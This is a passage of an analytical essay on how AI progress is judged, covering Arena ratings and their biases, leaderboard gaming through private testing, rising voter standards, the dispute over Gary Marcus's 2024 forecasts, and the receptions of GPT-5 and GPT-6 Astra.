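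expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

A model rated 100 points above another has an expected win share of 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)), or 64%. The share rises to 76% for a 200-point gap and 91%, or ten-to-one odds, for a 400-point gap. Chess ratings use the same scale.

Models that have led the table at different times are much closer together than that:

| Earlier leader | Later leader | Gap in points | Expected share for the later leader |
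|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (1,441) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (1,451) | 10 | 51.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (1,451) | a newer Google model (1,491) | 40 | 55.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (1,503) | Claude Fable 5 (1,504) | 1 | 50.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 (1,504) | Gemini 4 Argon (1,520) | 16 | 52.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (1,520) | Gemini 4 Carbon (1,527) | 7 | 51.0% |

The first row uses an autumn 2025 copy of LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview*. The second uses an unofficial copy of LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) from 5 December, which names only the companies, so the models are inferred from their scores and dates. The other three rows use the table that Arena (2026) published on 22 November, based on 9.2 million votes for 427 models.

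In the largest of these steps, voters would prefer the new leader about 56% of the time. In November, Gemini 4 Carbon led Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, by 24 points, which gives it an expected 53% of the votes between the two. Some of the gaps are also within the margin of error. In the December 2025 copy, the top two models were 10 points apart and each rating had an uncertainty of 7 points either way, so their order was not settled. More votes have steadied the newest figures. Carbon's rating was 1,526 on 18 November (Arena, 2026) and 1,527 four days later.

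Ratings from different years are harder to compare because the operators change how they collect votes. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), since May the table has included votes from ordinary one-model chats that the site converts into battles. The prompts in these chats tend to be longer and harder. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had already been talking to, so the operators added terms to the Bradley–Terry model to remove both biases. They warned that scores could shift slightly as they added older votes of this kind.

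### What a vote on everyday prompts misses

The Arena's text table is meant to show which model is best at everyday chat, and most everyday prompts are easy for every leading model. Suppose a new model wins 95% of the votes on the hardest 5% of prompts, while voters split evenly on the rest. Its overall share is 0.05 × 95% + 0.95 × 50%, or about 52%, which gives it a lead of only 16 rating points. A rival with no new abilities but a slightly more pleasing style would lead by 35 points if that style won it 55% of all votes.

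Voters may also fail to recognize the better answer to a hard question, since few will check a proof or run a program before they vote. Surge AI, which sells human evaluations of AI models, checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them, complaining that voters rewarded confident formatting over accuracy. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and some of the disagreements may be matters of taste, but people who vote quickly are still judging which answer looks better.

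Voters' preferences can diverge widely from measured capability. In November 2026, GPT-5 with high reasoning effort ranked 113th on the Arena, behind GPT-4.5 at 96th and a March 2025 version of GPT-4o at 101st. Only a few points may separate them, so this doesn't prove that people liked GPT-5 less. But GPT-5 was far ahead of GPT-4.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Arena voters showed no matching preference for it. Similarly, the newer Claude Fable 5.2 scored more than 11 points higher than Claude Fable 5 on a different edition of the index, but their Arena ratings are 1,502 and 1,504.

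GPT-6 Astra is another example. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored a record 62.7% under the standard set-up on a benchmark in which models must explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal themselves. It joined the Arena's text table on 11 September, eight days after its launch. In late November, no OpenAI model was in the table's top fifteen.

Filtering the votes by subject only partly solves the problem. About a third of the votes in the November table concern software and IT. In Arena (2026), the top two models were one point apart on these votes. In June 2026 the operators added a separate Agent Arena, which ranks models on longer tasks by what users do, such as downloading the resulting files or asking for another attempt.

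Whether any of this is a flaw depends on who the community is. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric" in their 2024 slides on *Chatbot Arena*. If Marcus's community is the general public, a nearly flat rating fairly reflects that recent advances have made little difference to the answers people get, but if it is researchers, the rating is based mostly on the wrong questions.

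### Private testing and the Llama 4 episode

The rating has also drawn criticism because companies can prepare for it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million battles and found that some companies could test many unreleased versions of a model on the Arena and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, or 43 including those on the Arena's separate leaderboard for images.

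Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. Each measured rating is the true strength plus some random error, and the error in the highest rating is probably positive. If the error has a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score among 20 identical versions will be about 19 points too high on average.

Singh and colleagues simulated a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions, although a summary box in the same paper gives about 100 points from ten. In a real test, they submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

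LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depends on how much spread the researchers assume, and that they chose this spread arbitrarily. It calculated that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes each adds about 11 points, an advantage that disappears as new votes come in. LMArena also correctly pointed out that the error margins of the two identical copies overlap. This doesn't answer the criticism, because a company allowed to publish the higher score still benefits until enough new votes arrive.

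According to The Decoder, the researchers replied that LMArena's calculation unrealistically treats all versions as equally good. If the versions differ in quality, new votes will not remove the winner's advantage. LMArena considers this a good thing because the test has helped a company find its best model. But "best" here means most liked by Arena voters, and a company that selects for their taste may end up with a model that is no better at anything else.

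The community's verdict on Llama 4 in the Arena table on launch day was about a model that the public couldn't use. Meta had tuned a version of the Maverick model for the site, where it reached second place, but released a different version. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in an interview quoted by Willison (2025) that the released model had no such tuning, "so it's further down". In November 2026 the released Maverick was in 260th place. Much of that fall is due to newer models, but Maverick was also behind a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, which was in 236th.

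Singh and colleagues also argued that access to Arena data helps companies train models to score well on the Arena. They estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts similar to the Arena's, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the result doesn't establish a gain with human voters. The experiment makes such a gain plausible, although it didn't measure human votes.

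Both sides have a stake in the argument, since several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which develops models that compete on the Arena. LMArena denied favouring anyone and said every company could test as many versions as its capacity allowed. It also promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, its score would be marked as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

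### How early opinions influence later ones

Arena voters judge without seeing how others voted, but most people who form a view of a new model have already read someone else's opinion of it. An experiment with pop songs shows how this can affect a collective verdict. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked.

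The researchers randomly assigned some visitors to see only the names of the bands and songs when choosing. The others also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group into eight "worlds", each of which started with zero downloads and showed visitors only its own counts. The experiment therefore repeated the same process eight times, with the same songs and the same kind of audience.

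Seeing the counts made the popular songs more popular and the unpopular ones less so in all eight worlds. It also made success harder to predict, since a song could do much better in one world than in another. Both effects were larger in a second experiment, in which the site listed the songs in order of popularity. The songs that independent listeners liked best still rarely did badly, and those they liked least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

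*Leading the Herd astray* reports a follow-up with 12,207 people in which the researchers inverted the songs' popularity counts. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, although the reversal didn't hold for the market as a whole.

A model launches only once, so nobody can see what the verdict would have been if the first widely read review had been more favorable. The comparison with songs is imperfect because people can check whether a program runs, whereas a song is a matter of taste. But Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger outside their experiment, where there is also marketing and media attention. A very good or very bad model would probably get the reception it deserves, but early opinions could decide a middling case, such as whether an advance is "huge" or merely large.

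Copying also makes agreement less informative. Suppose nine reviewers each have a 70% chance of judging a model correctly. If they work independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If eight of them repeat what the first one wrote, their unanimous verdict is right only 70% of the time, so it is weaker evidence than the independent majority's.

### Why standards rise

People judge a model against what they expected of it, and falling short tends to affect their verdict more than exceeding expectations by the same amount. Expectations rise as models improve, so the verdict on the same model can change over time.

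Chen and colleagues tested this with 1.26 million Arena votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024. They compared votes on the same pair of models at different times, using only models whose versions were fixed. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose for all fourteen pairs that received many votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

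The rise was still 1.57 points a month after Chen and colleagues adjusted for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts and the length of the conversations, so harder prompts alone don't seem to explain it. They also found a rise when they followed the same voters over time, though they could identify voters only by network address. Voters who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote, which suggests that they had picked up their standards elsewhere.

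In 2024, when voters chose one answer over the other, the stronger model won about as often in August as in January. Their judgment of which model was better stayed stable, but their judgment of what was good enough became stricter. Marcus's question is closer to the second judgment, because a judge has to decide whether an advance is "huge", not just which model is ahead. At the pace Chen and colleagues measured, the share of voters who reject both answers from an unchanged pair of models would rise by about 21 percentage points in a year, though nobody knows whether that pace continued after August 2024.

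Voters' standards can rise as fast as models improve. An average model on the Arena in August 2024 would be expected to win about 78% of the vote against an average model from May 2023. Yet "both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes at the start of that period and 20.6% at the end.

People also compare a new model with the last one they used. Chen and colleagues found no sign of this in the short term, since voters who had just seen a strong model weren't harsher on the next pair. Weeks of daily use could have an effect that one anonymous answer does not, but the Arena data don't record which other models people use. Other things also changed during the same months, so the data can't prove that better models caused the stricter standards.

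A survey can correct for much of this drift by including old models. Chen and colleagues used votes on other unchanged pairs to estimate how much stricter voters had become each month. When they subtracted that estimate from a model's own results, the average rise fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A survey on GPT-6 could likewise ask people to rate its answers and saved ones from GPT-4 and GPT-5 in the same sitting, without saying which model wrote them, so that respondents apply the same standard to all three generations.

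## The dispute over the reasoning models of 2024

In mid-2025, a group of people who followed AI closely argued over whether 2024 had brought a massive advance, even though they had seen the same benchmark scores and used many of the same models. They were arguing about seven forecasts that Marcus had posted on 10 March 2024.

GPT-4 was then almost a year old, and its rivals were only just catching up. In *The GPT-4 barrier has finally been broken*, Willison (2024) counted four models from four companies, all released within four weeks, that scored close to GPT-4 or above it. Marcus argued in an essay for GPT-4's first anniversary that OpenAI had no huge advantage over these competitors and that price wars were likely. Six days after Marcus posted his list, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI, made a very different forecast, calling the year since GPT-4's release "the slowest 12 months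 of AI progress for quite some time to come" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

### Two gradings of one list

Marcus graded his list around New Year 2025, in the same post as his forecasts for the coming year. He found all seven items "pretty much right on the money", with "a possible asterisk" for o3. Some months later he asked Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum on rationality and AI, for a critique. Habryka gave the list 3.25 out of 7:

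| Marcus's forecast for 2024 | Habryka's score |
|---|---|
| 7–10 GPT-4 level models | 0.35 |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5) | 0 |
| Price wars | 1 |
| Very little moat for anyone (no company with a lasting advantage) | 0.8 |
| No robust solution to hallucinations (false statements that models present as fact) | 1 |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 0 |
| Modest profits, split 7–10 ways | 0.1 |

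Habryka wrote down the opposite of each forecast and asked which version better described what had happened. This helps because a vague forecast nearly always fits some of the facts, and a reader who looks only at the forecast tends to notice those. For corporate adoption, he took the opposite of "modest" to be either almost no adoption or one of the fastest adoptions of any technology in US history, and he thought the second was obviously true. Marcus replied that many companies had tried AI, but he did not count trials as adoption.

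Forecasts that give a range do poorly under this method. The opposite of "7–10 GPT-4 level models" is "fewer than 7 or more than 10", and Habryka counted more than 20. Marcus answered that only about two such models existed when he made the forecast and that people had found his number surprisingly high. One commenter pointed out that "7 or more" would have been right. The commenter also recalled that people in Habryka's circle had been expecting dozens of these models since mid-2023, so Marcus's number seemed low to them.

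The method is least reliable for the item about a massive advance, because the item contains a bracket and so has more than one possible opposite. The choice of opposite largely determines the grade before anyone looks at benchmarks. Habryka chose "There was a massive advance in frontier model AI in 2024", which he considered plainly true. But if the bracket defines what Marcus meant by a massive advance, the opposite is "OpenAI released a GPT-5 that did not disappoint", which is plainly false.

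### What o1 and o3 scored at first

Habryka's case rested on the reasoning models. OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 and compared it with GPT-4o. These are the scores for one attempt at each question, from OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), with the change in odds added:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 74.4% | 28 |
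| MATH (easier competition problems) | 60.3% | 94.8% | 12 |
| GPQA Diamond, physics | 59.5% | 92.8% | 8.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, chemistry | 40.2% | 64.7% | 2.7 |
| GPQA Diamond, biology | 61.6% | 69.2% | 1.4 |
| MMMU (questions with images) | 69.1% | 78.2% | 1.6 |
| MMLU (questions on many subjects) | 88.0% | 90.8% | 1.3 |

OpenAI also reported a score of 83% on the AIME, which it got by taking o1's most common answer from 64 attempts at each problem. In simulated programming contests, o1 did better than 89% of human competitors, while GPT-4o did better than 11%.

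The gains were enormous in mathematics and smaller in subjects that involved less calculation. Even within a single science test, physics scores improved far more than biology scores. The biology result is weak evidence by itself, since the published scores suggest there were only 19 biology questions. But OpenAI found the same pattern when it asked people to compare anonymous answers to open-ended prompts. People preferred o1-preview, the early version available to the public, by a large margin for data analysis, programming and mathematics, but did not prefer it for some language tasks.

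OpenAI presented o3 on 20 December 2024. Neowin's *OpenAI introduces o3 and o3 Mini reasoning models* reports that o3 scored 96.7% on the AIME, compared with 83.3% for o1, and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, 22.8 points above o1. OpenAI claimed 25.2% on FrontierMath, where SiliconANGLE (2024) put the previous record at about 2%.

OpenAI produced those figures itself, but the result that impressed people most came from ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI visual puzzles, which tested o3 on 100 private tasks. GPT-4 had scored 2% on the benchmark and GPT-4o 5%, according to Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3*. o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. François Chollet, who created the test, wrote in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that this was "not merely incremental improvement, but a genuine breakthrough", but that o3 still failed some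 very easy tasks and was not AGI.

The comparison with GPT-4o makes the step look bigger than it was. In ARC Prize's results for 2024, o1-preview scored 18%, and the best other entry, by Jeremy Berman, scored 53.6%. OpenAI had also trained the version of o3 that was tested on three-quarters of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize did not know how much that helped. Even at its cheaper setting, o3 cost about $26 a puzzle, while ARC Prize could pay a person $5 to solve one.

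Chollet argued that nobody could have got o3's results by putting more compute into GPT-4, and that further progress depended on new ideas. Marcus had been predicting since 2022 that the gains from scaling alone would run out. In the later dispute, o3's results can therefore count both against his forecast of no massive advance and in favour of his theory about why progress would slow.

### Announced but not released

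Only a small group could use o3 when 2024 ended. Goldman (2024), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin the ‘next phase’*, reported that only safety researchers could apply for access and that OpenAI had not confirmed a release date. Marcus added his asterisk because outsiders had not yet been able to examine the model. Habryka replied that the forecast was about whether an advance happened, not whether consumers could buy it. In his view, o3 counted because OpenAI had finished training and evaluating it by the end of the year.

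Later events weakened that second claim. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it confirmed that the released model was different from the one ARC Prize had tested. OpenAI had tuned the new version for chat and gave it less computation per answer. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that this version scored 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at the medium one. At the high setting, it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, but it tended to return answers to the easier puzzles first, so this figure is not comparable with the December score.

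Marcus was right to be wary of a demonstration, because the product did worse on the test that had caused the most excitement. But the December model existed, and an independent organization had tested it on private puzzles. o3 counts as an advance of 2024 if a laboratory only has to show that something is possible, but as an advance of 2025 if the public has to be able to use it.

Whether to count o3 matters less than the length of the argument suggests, because OpenAI had already released o1 by December. One commenter thought that o1-pro, a slower and more expensive version released that month, already showed huge gains over GPT-4 Turbo in science, mathematics and programming. A grader who agrees doesn't need to consider o3. Counting o3 changes the grade only for someone who considers o1 a large advance and o3 a massive one.

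### The missing GPT-5

Marcus was most annoyed by his zero on this item. He replied that nearly everyone had expected GPT-5 soon, that he had taken a risk by predicting otherwise, and that he had used GPT-5 as an "explicit specific yardstick". OpenAI did not release GPT-5 in 2024, so the yardstick was not met. He had made a similar point in a column for Fortune (February 2025), arguing that OpenAI had implicitly acknowledged that it did not yet have GPT-5.

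His account of what people expected is partly right, since a prediction market in January 2024 had favoured a release that year. Another commenter, who said they had grown steadily less optimistic about language models during 2024, agreed with him on the substance. This person said that people in late 2023 had talked as if GPT-5 were months away, and that the benefits of scale seemed to have slowed after GPT-4.

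Others objected that Marcus had not simply predicted the absence of GPT-5. He had written "No massive advance", followed by a bracket that also allowed for a disappointing GPT-5. One commenter pointed out that the forecast could therefore come true even if GPT-5 arrived, provided it was bad, and could fail without GPT-5 if something else was a massive advance. Another noticed that, on Marcus's reading, OpenAI could have turned his forecast from right to wrong by calling one of its reasoning models GPT-5, without any difference in the technology. This commenter leaned towards judging the advance rather than the name, but thought half credit would also be reasonable.

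Giving Marcus half credit seems fair. In March 2024 "GPT-5" was a sensible stand-in for the next big step, because most people assumed OpenAI would call it that. The name stopped being a good stand-in in September, when OpenAI started a new numbering series with o1. Marcus could not have known this. But a forecaster who uses a name to stand for an advance takes the risk that the advance will arrive under a different name, and he can't then judge his forecast by the name alone.

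### Is a lopsided advance massive?

The sceptics' best argument was that a better base model improves everything built on top of it, while reasoning training does not. The sceptic who made it suspected OpenAI of releasing the reasoning models to distract investors from its failure to produce an impressive new base model. A more moderate commenter accepted that models had been improving broadly, but attributed this to better data and algorithms and the use of large models to train smaller ones, not to reasoning.

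Patel and colleagues' business-school test lends some support to the moderate version, since most of the improvement came with GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model. OpenAI (2025) itself advertised o3-mini, released on 31 January 2025, for its "particular strength in science, math, and coding".

But the gains of 2024 reached beyond mathematics and code. One person tested models on 436 puzzles from Connections, a *New York Times* game in which players sort words into hidden groups. GPT-4o scored 26.5 and o1-preview scored 87.1. The puzzles are about language, but each has a single correct solution. The results suggest that the gains may be concentrated in questions with checkable answers, which include much more than mathematics.

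Two other published gradings went against Marcus on this item. The blogger lhl marked it wrong shortly after the o3 announcement, for reasons that went well beyond reasoning models. He listed systems that handled speech, images and video, and noted that GPT-4 had launched with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, while Google now offered up to 2 million. He also counted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, as a meaningful leap over the original GPT-4. The compiler of a yearly list of AI predictions found Marcus approximately right about ordinary chat models but thought "massive" was a fair word for o1 and o3.

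The blogger's argument works only if an advance can be spread over many products. Marcus's wording allows this, since "No massive advance" refers to the whole year, not a single model. It also doesn't require the advance to be broad. Marcus added "across the board" to his forecast for 2025, after he had seen o1. A huge gain in mathematics and programming alone could therefore falsify the 2024 forecast but not the 2025 one.

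Judging the forecast still requires deciding how large a "massive" advance is. The moderate commenter proposed the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 as the standard and guessed that all of 2024's progress, up to o3, was comparable. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the 2024 gain of 16.5 points was larger than GPT-4's gain of about 7 points in 2023, though the 2023 estimate is very uncertain. The commenter would have scored the forecast between 0 and 0.2, and doubted that even GPT-4 had been a significant step towards AGI.

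### Does reasoning training add ability or draw it out?

The moderate commenter also named three discoveries that could make reasoning models look less important in hindsight. Reinforcement learning might only draw out abilities the base model already had. It might stop producing gains as companies spent more on it. Or its benefits might not extend beyond the tasks that are easiest to check.

The first worry comes from how the training works. The model learns from its own attempts, so if it never produces a correct answer to a problem, there is nothing to reward. Researchers study this with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model solves a problem in a share p of its attempts:

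pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 47% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. Suppose training raises its single-attempt rate to 50%. Users will see a large improvement, even though the old model could already solve the problem occasionally. If the old model can, given thousands of attempts, solve every problem the trained model can, then training has made good answers more frequent without adding new ones.

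Researchers disagree about what the experiments show. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) cites studies on both sides and argues that training adds new abilities, because it can improve simple steps until the model can chain them together. Suppose a problem has ten steps and a model gets each one right 40% of the time. It almost never solves the whole problem, succeeding about once in 9,500 attempts. If training on shorter problems raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it solves the long problem 35% of the time. In a case like this, the same change can be described as "drawing out" the model's existing ability to do each step or "adding" the ability to solve the whole problem.

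The distinction matters little for grading Marcus's forecast, because users could not reach whatever hidden ability GPT-4o had by asking repeatedly and taking the most common answer. Doing so with 64 attempts raised its AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. The distinction matters more for future progress, because a method that only draws out existing ability must eventually stop producing gains unless base models improve too.

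The second worry has not come true so far. When OpenAI released o3, it reported that performance kept improving with more compute for reinforcement learning. The best reasoning models continued to gain about 14 index points a year until mid-2026.

On the third, experiments with open models show that gains in mathematics transfer to other tasks, but unevenly. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared more than 20 models that did well on mathematics tests. Models trained by reinforcement learning usually improved on other tasks too, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often got worse outside mathematics. The same difference appeared in a controlled experiment that trained models on mathematics alone. This is evidence against the idea that training on mathematics improves a model only at mathematics, at least for the kind of training that OpenAI used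 for o1.

Mathematics tests are a poor guide to how broadly a reasoning model has improved, because almost any reasoning training raises the scores. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that a small model's mathematics score rose whether it trained on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. Its science score rose somewhat with training on the other subjects, but its logic and puzzle scores rose mainly with training on logic and puzzles. *REASONING GYM* (2025) similarly found that models trained on games stayed poor at games but gained 21.8% in algebra.

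*Breaking Barriers* (2025) suggests why some subjects benefit less. It labelled the steps in models' written reasoning and measured how much the mix of steps differed between subjects, with 0 meaning an identical mix. The difference was 0.18 between mathematics and code, and 0.69 between code and knowledge-heavy subjects. If there were only two kinds of step, 0.18 would be roughly the difference between a 60:40 mix and a 40:60 one, and 0.69 the difference between 70:30 and 30:70. Practice at programming may involve too few of the steps that questions about law or medicine require.

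These studies used open models, usually much smaller than o1, and many of their test tasks have checkable answers. They make it unlikely that reasoning training improves only mathematics and code, but they don't show that it improves everything.

### Facts and meanings

Evidence has resolved or narrowed some of the factual disagreements. In April 2025, OpenAI confirmed that the o3 it released was a different version from the one it had shown. The transfer experiments partly show how far reasoning training generalises, but researchers have not settled whether it creates new abilities.

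No experiment can settle whether an unreleased model counts, whether the bracketed text defines "massive advance" or gives an example of it, or how large an advance must be to count as "massive". Someone who reads the bracketed text as a definition would have to mark the forecast correct even if o1 had doubled GPT-4's score in every field, so the argument about transfer is irrelevant to them.

One commenter showed how Marcus could have avoided the dispute with a longer forecast. Marcus would have predicted that no company would publicly release a system in 2024 that was as great an advance over GPT-4 in broad capabilities as GPT-4 was over GPT-3, and whose gains came from scaling up pre-training. "Publicly release" rules out o3, "broad" addresses gains that were concentrated in some areas, the comparison with GPT-3 specifies how large the advance must be, and the clause about pre-training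 excludes reasoning models. The commenter thought this version would have been clearly correct, and that hardly anyone they knew would have bet against it.

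## How GPT-5 and GPT-6 were received

Few people outside the field had heard of o1 and o3, but many more judged GPT-5 (7 August 2025) and GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026), which each carried a new whole number. Many people who follow AI closely found GPT-5 disappointing, but Astra impressed some of them, including Marcus. Yet GPT-5 was the larger gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), scoring about 24 points above GPT-4, while Astra scored only about 16 points above GPT-5.

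### What people expected of GPT-5

Sam Altman advertised GPT-5 with a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying space station from *Star Wars*, in a post that drew almost six million views. In the launch broadcast, he said that using the model was like talking to a PhD-level expert in any subject. Two days later, Marcus called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". He wrote that many people had sincerely expected it to be AGI.

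A new GPT number had also come to mean a model that could do something its predecessor barely could. Peter Wildeford, who forecasts AI progress, recalled in *GPT-5: a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people* that GPT-2 was the first language model that could write coherent paragraphs, GPT-3 could follow instructions to some extent, and GPT-4 could ace a bar exam and help programmers. He also repeated a rumour that OpenAI had considered o1, o3 and GPT-4.5 for the name GPT-5 and decided that none of them was good enough. Anyone who believed the rumour would have expected GPT-5 to be clearly better than all three.

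### The verdicts on GPT-5

Wildeford called GPT-5 an incremental step on benchmarks and said experts found it "meh". In Epoch AI's tests, it scored below Claude Opus 4.1 on SWE-bench Verified and about level with Google's and xAI's models on GPQA. It did not beat xAI's Grok 4 on either version of the ARC-AGI puzzles. It came first on a test of research skills, but by less than the margin of error. The mathematician Daniel Litt noticed no improvement in his work, and the election forecaster Jesse Richardson did not find it good at forecasting elections. Wildeford left out early testers who praise every release and concluded that the consensus among people with a good track record was "incremental improvement".

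Wildeford was not disappointed, because he had predicted this. Before METR published GPT-5's time horizon, he had used his own model to estimate it at 2 hours 54 minutes, with a 90% range of 1.4 to 4.4 hours. METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes, about a third of a doubling lower and well inside the range. He kept his median date for AGI at 2033. After the o3 demonstration in December 2024, some optimists had thought that reinforcement learning might produce extremely fast progress throughout 2025. Wildeford counted the result against that idea, because if it were right, GPT-5 should have been a leap.

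Marcus described the same modest step as a failure. Within hours of the launch, users were posting the kinds of errors they had found in every earlier model, and a researcher Marcus relies on for chess tests confirmed that GPT-5 still struggled to follow the rules. Marcus wrote that he would have been impressed if users had gone a week without finding many ridiculous errors. He granted that GPT-5 might be a moderate improvement and might be cheaper.

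However, Marcus's case for calling GPT-5 incremental compares it with the wrong model. He observed that people had seen GPT-3 as a radical advance over GPT-2, and GPT-4 as a radical advance over GPT-3, but that GPT-5 was "barely better" than Grok 4. Those earlier advances were measured against the previous generation, whereas Grok 4 had come out only four weeks before GPT-5. In Epoch AI's figures, GPT-5 is 3 points above Grok 4 and 24 points above GPT-4. "Barely better than Grok 4" is a fair description, but it doesn't show that the step from GPT-4 was small.

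Two weeks after the launch, Newport asked whether AI might not get much better for a while. He argued that GPT-3 and GPT-4 had improved so much because of pre-training, and that companies turned to post-training when pre-training began to yield smaller gains. He compared pre-training to building a car and post-training to tuning it, which makes a sedan faster but doesn't turn it into a sports car. Marcus told Newport that he didn't hear many companies say the 2025 models were much more useful than the 2024 ones, even though the newer models scored higher on benchmarks.

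### The model and its launch

Some of the anger in August 2025 was about how OpenAI introduced GPT-5. Users whom Marcus cites said the router between its fast and reasoning models was a mess. OpenAI also withdrew GPT-4o. Newport counted more than 4,000 signatures on a petition to bring it back, and OpenAI gave in.

The petition is poor evidence about GPT-5's capability. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, so the 4,000 signatories were about six in every million. They were also asking for GPT-4o, a much weaker model by Epoch AI's measure. Its last version in Epoch AI's table scores 129.4, about 21 points below GPT-5. People who preferred it must have valued something that benchmarks don't measure, such as its manner in conversation.

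Many users may not have tried GPT-5 at its best. Wildeford estimated that 98% of ChatGPT's users paid nothing, and he said the free version did not seem to include extended reasoning. Under Newport's post, a specialist in a narrow academic field complained that ChatGPT was terrible at their work, but their employer allowed only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Another reader urged them to try GPT-5's reasoning mode and said the $200-a-month Pro version would amaze them. The specialist tried the reasoning mode on a work problem and thought the answer might be better than GPT-4.1's, but it still included invented references. This was only one person's test, but the exchange shows how easily people arguing about "GPT-5" could be talking about different models.

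The people most likely to publish an opinion of GPT-5 had usually been paying for OpenAI's best models already, so they had most of the improvement over GPT-4 before August. On the index, o1 had delivered 69% of that improvement by December 2024, and o3-pro, a slower and more powerful version of o3, had raised the share to 90% by June 2025. Wildeford thought in hindsight that OpenAI should have given the name GPT-5 to o1, which seemed to him the closest thing to a real break from earlier models.

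He thought everyday users gained more. They got a faster model that was easier to use and made fewer false statements, and they no longer had to choose between models with names like "4o" and "o4". GPT-5 may have been a large improvement for most users in the same week that experts called it a small one.

### Opinion in the following months

Marcus remained critical. On 3 September 2025, he published an essay in *The New York Times* titled "The Fever Dream of Imminent 'Superintelligence' Is Finally Breaking", in which he complained that GPT-5 "was supposed to be a game-changer" (quoted in Simanaitis, *Rethinking A.I. Part 1*, 2025). In December, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he argued that language models were useful but were not delivering the revolution that developers had promised, and probably never would. He was judging the whole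 technology, and one critic's unchanged view is weak evidence of what programmers or ordinary users thought of GPT-5 by then.

In August, Marcus expected GPT-5 to stay ahead of other models for no more than a couple of months. Its lead over other companies' models on the index lasted a little longer, until Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, fifteen weeks after GPT-5's launch. OpenAI's own GPT-5 Pro had narrowly passed it in October.

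ECI scores contradict the idea that AI had stopped improving for a while. The best score rose from 150.0 to 162.5 in the ten months after GPT-5 came out, a gain about 1.7 times as large as the one from o1 to GPT-5. Newport could reply that he never doubted benchmark scores would rise, and that his complaint was that higher scores no longer brought large gains in practical use.

### GPT-6 Astra and the "AGI era"

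OpenAI made an even bigger claim for GPT-6. Greg Brockman told reporters it was reasonable to feel that "we are now in the AGI era", and said people might one day look back on Astra as the model that marked AGI's arrival. Axios reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Three days later, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, a major OpenAI partner, posted that AGI had arrived.

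Marcus answered within hours. According to *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the research firm Forrester, he objected that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions" and was trying to settle a scientific question by corporate decree. Forrester agrees with this criticism of Huang but also criticizes Marcus. It says he helped write a definition of AGI, then moved the debate to ten requirements taken from a bet, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence.

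Academics raised similar doubts in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do but Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney argued that no definition of AGI was stable enough to test OpenAI's claim against. OpenAI's charter, for example, refers to most "economically valuable work", but which work counts as valuable depends on wages, laws and what a society chooses to reward. Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

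None of these objections is about the size of the step from earlier models, which Marcus judged much more favorably than he had judged GPT-5's. gleem quotes his first reaction in *On Progress Toward AGI*, which was that Astra looked "pretty impressive" and that multiple reports suggested "a genuine advance". He may have been more generous because Astra appeared to build and use symbolic models of the world, meaning explicit descriptions of objects and rules, which he has argued for years that AI needs. Still, his two verdicts are useful to compare because they come from the same person.

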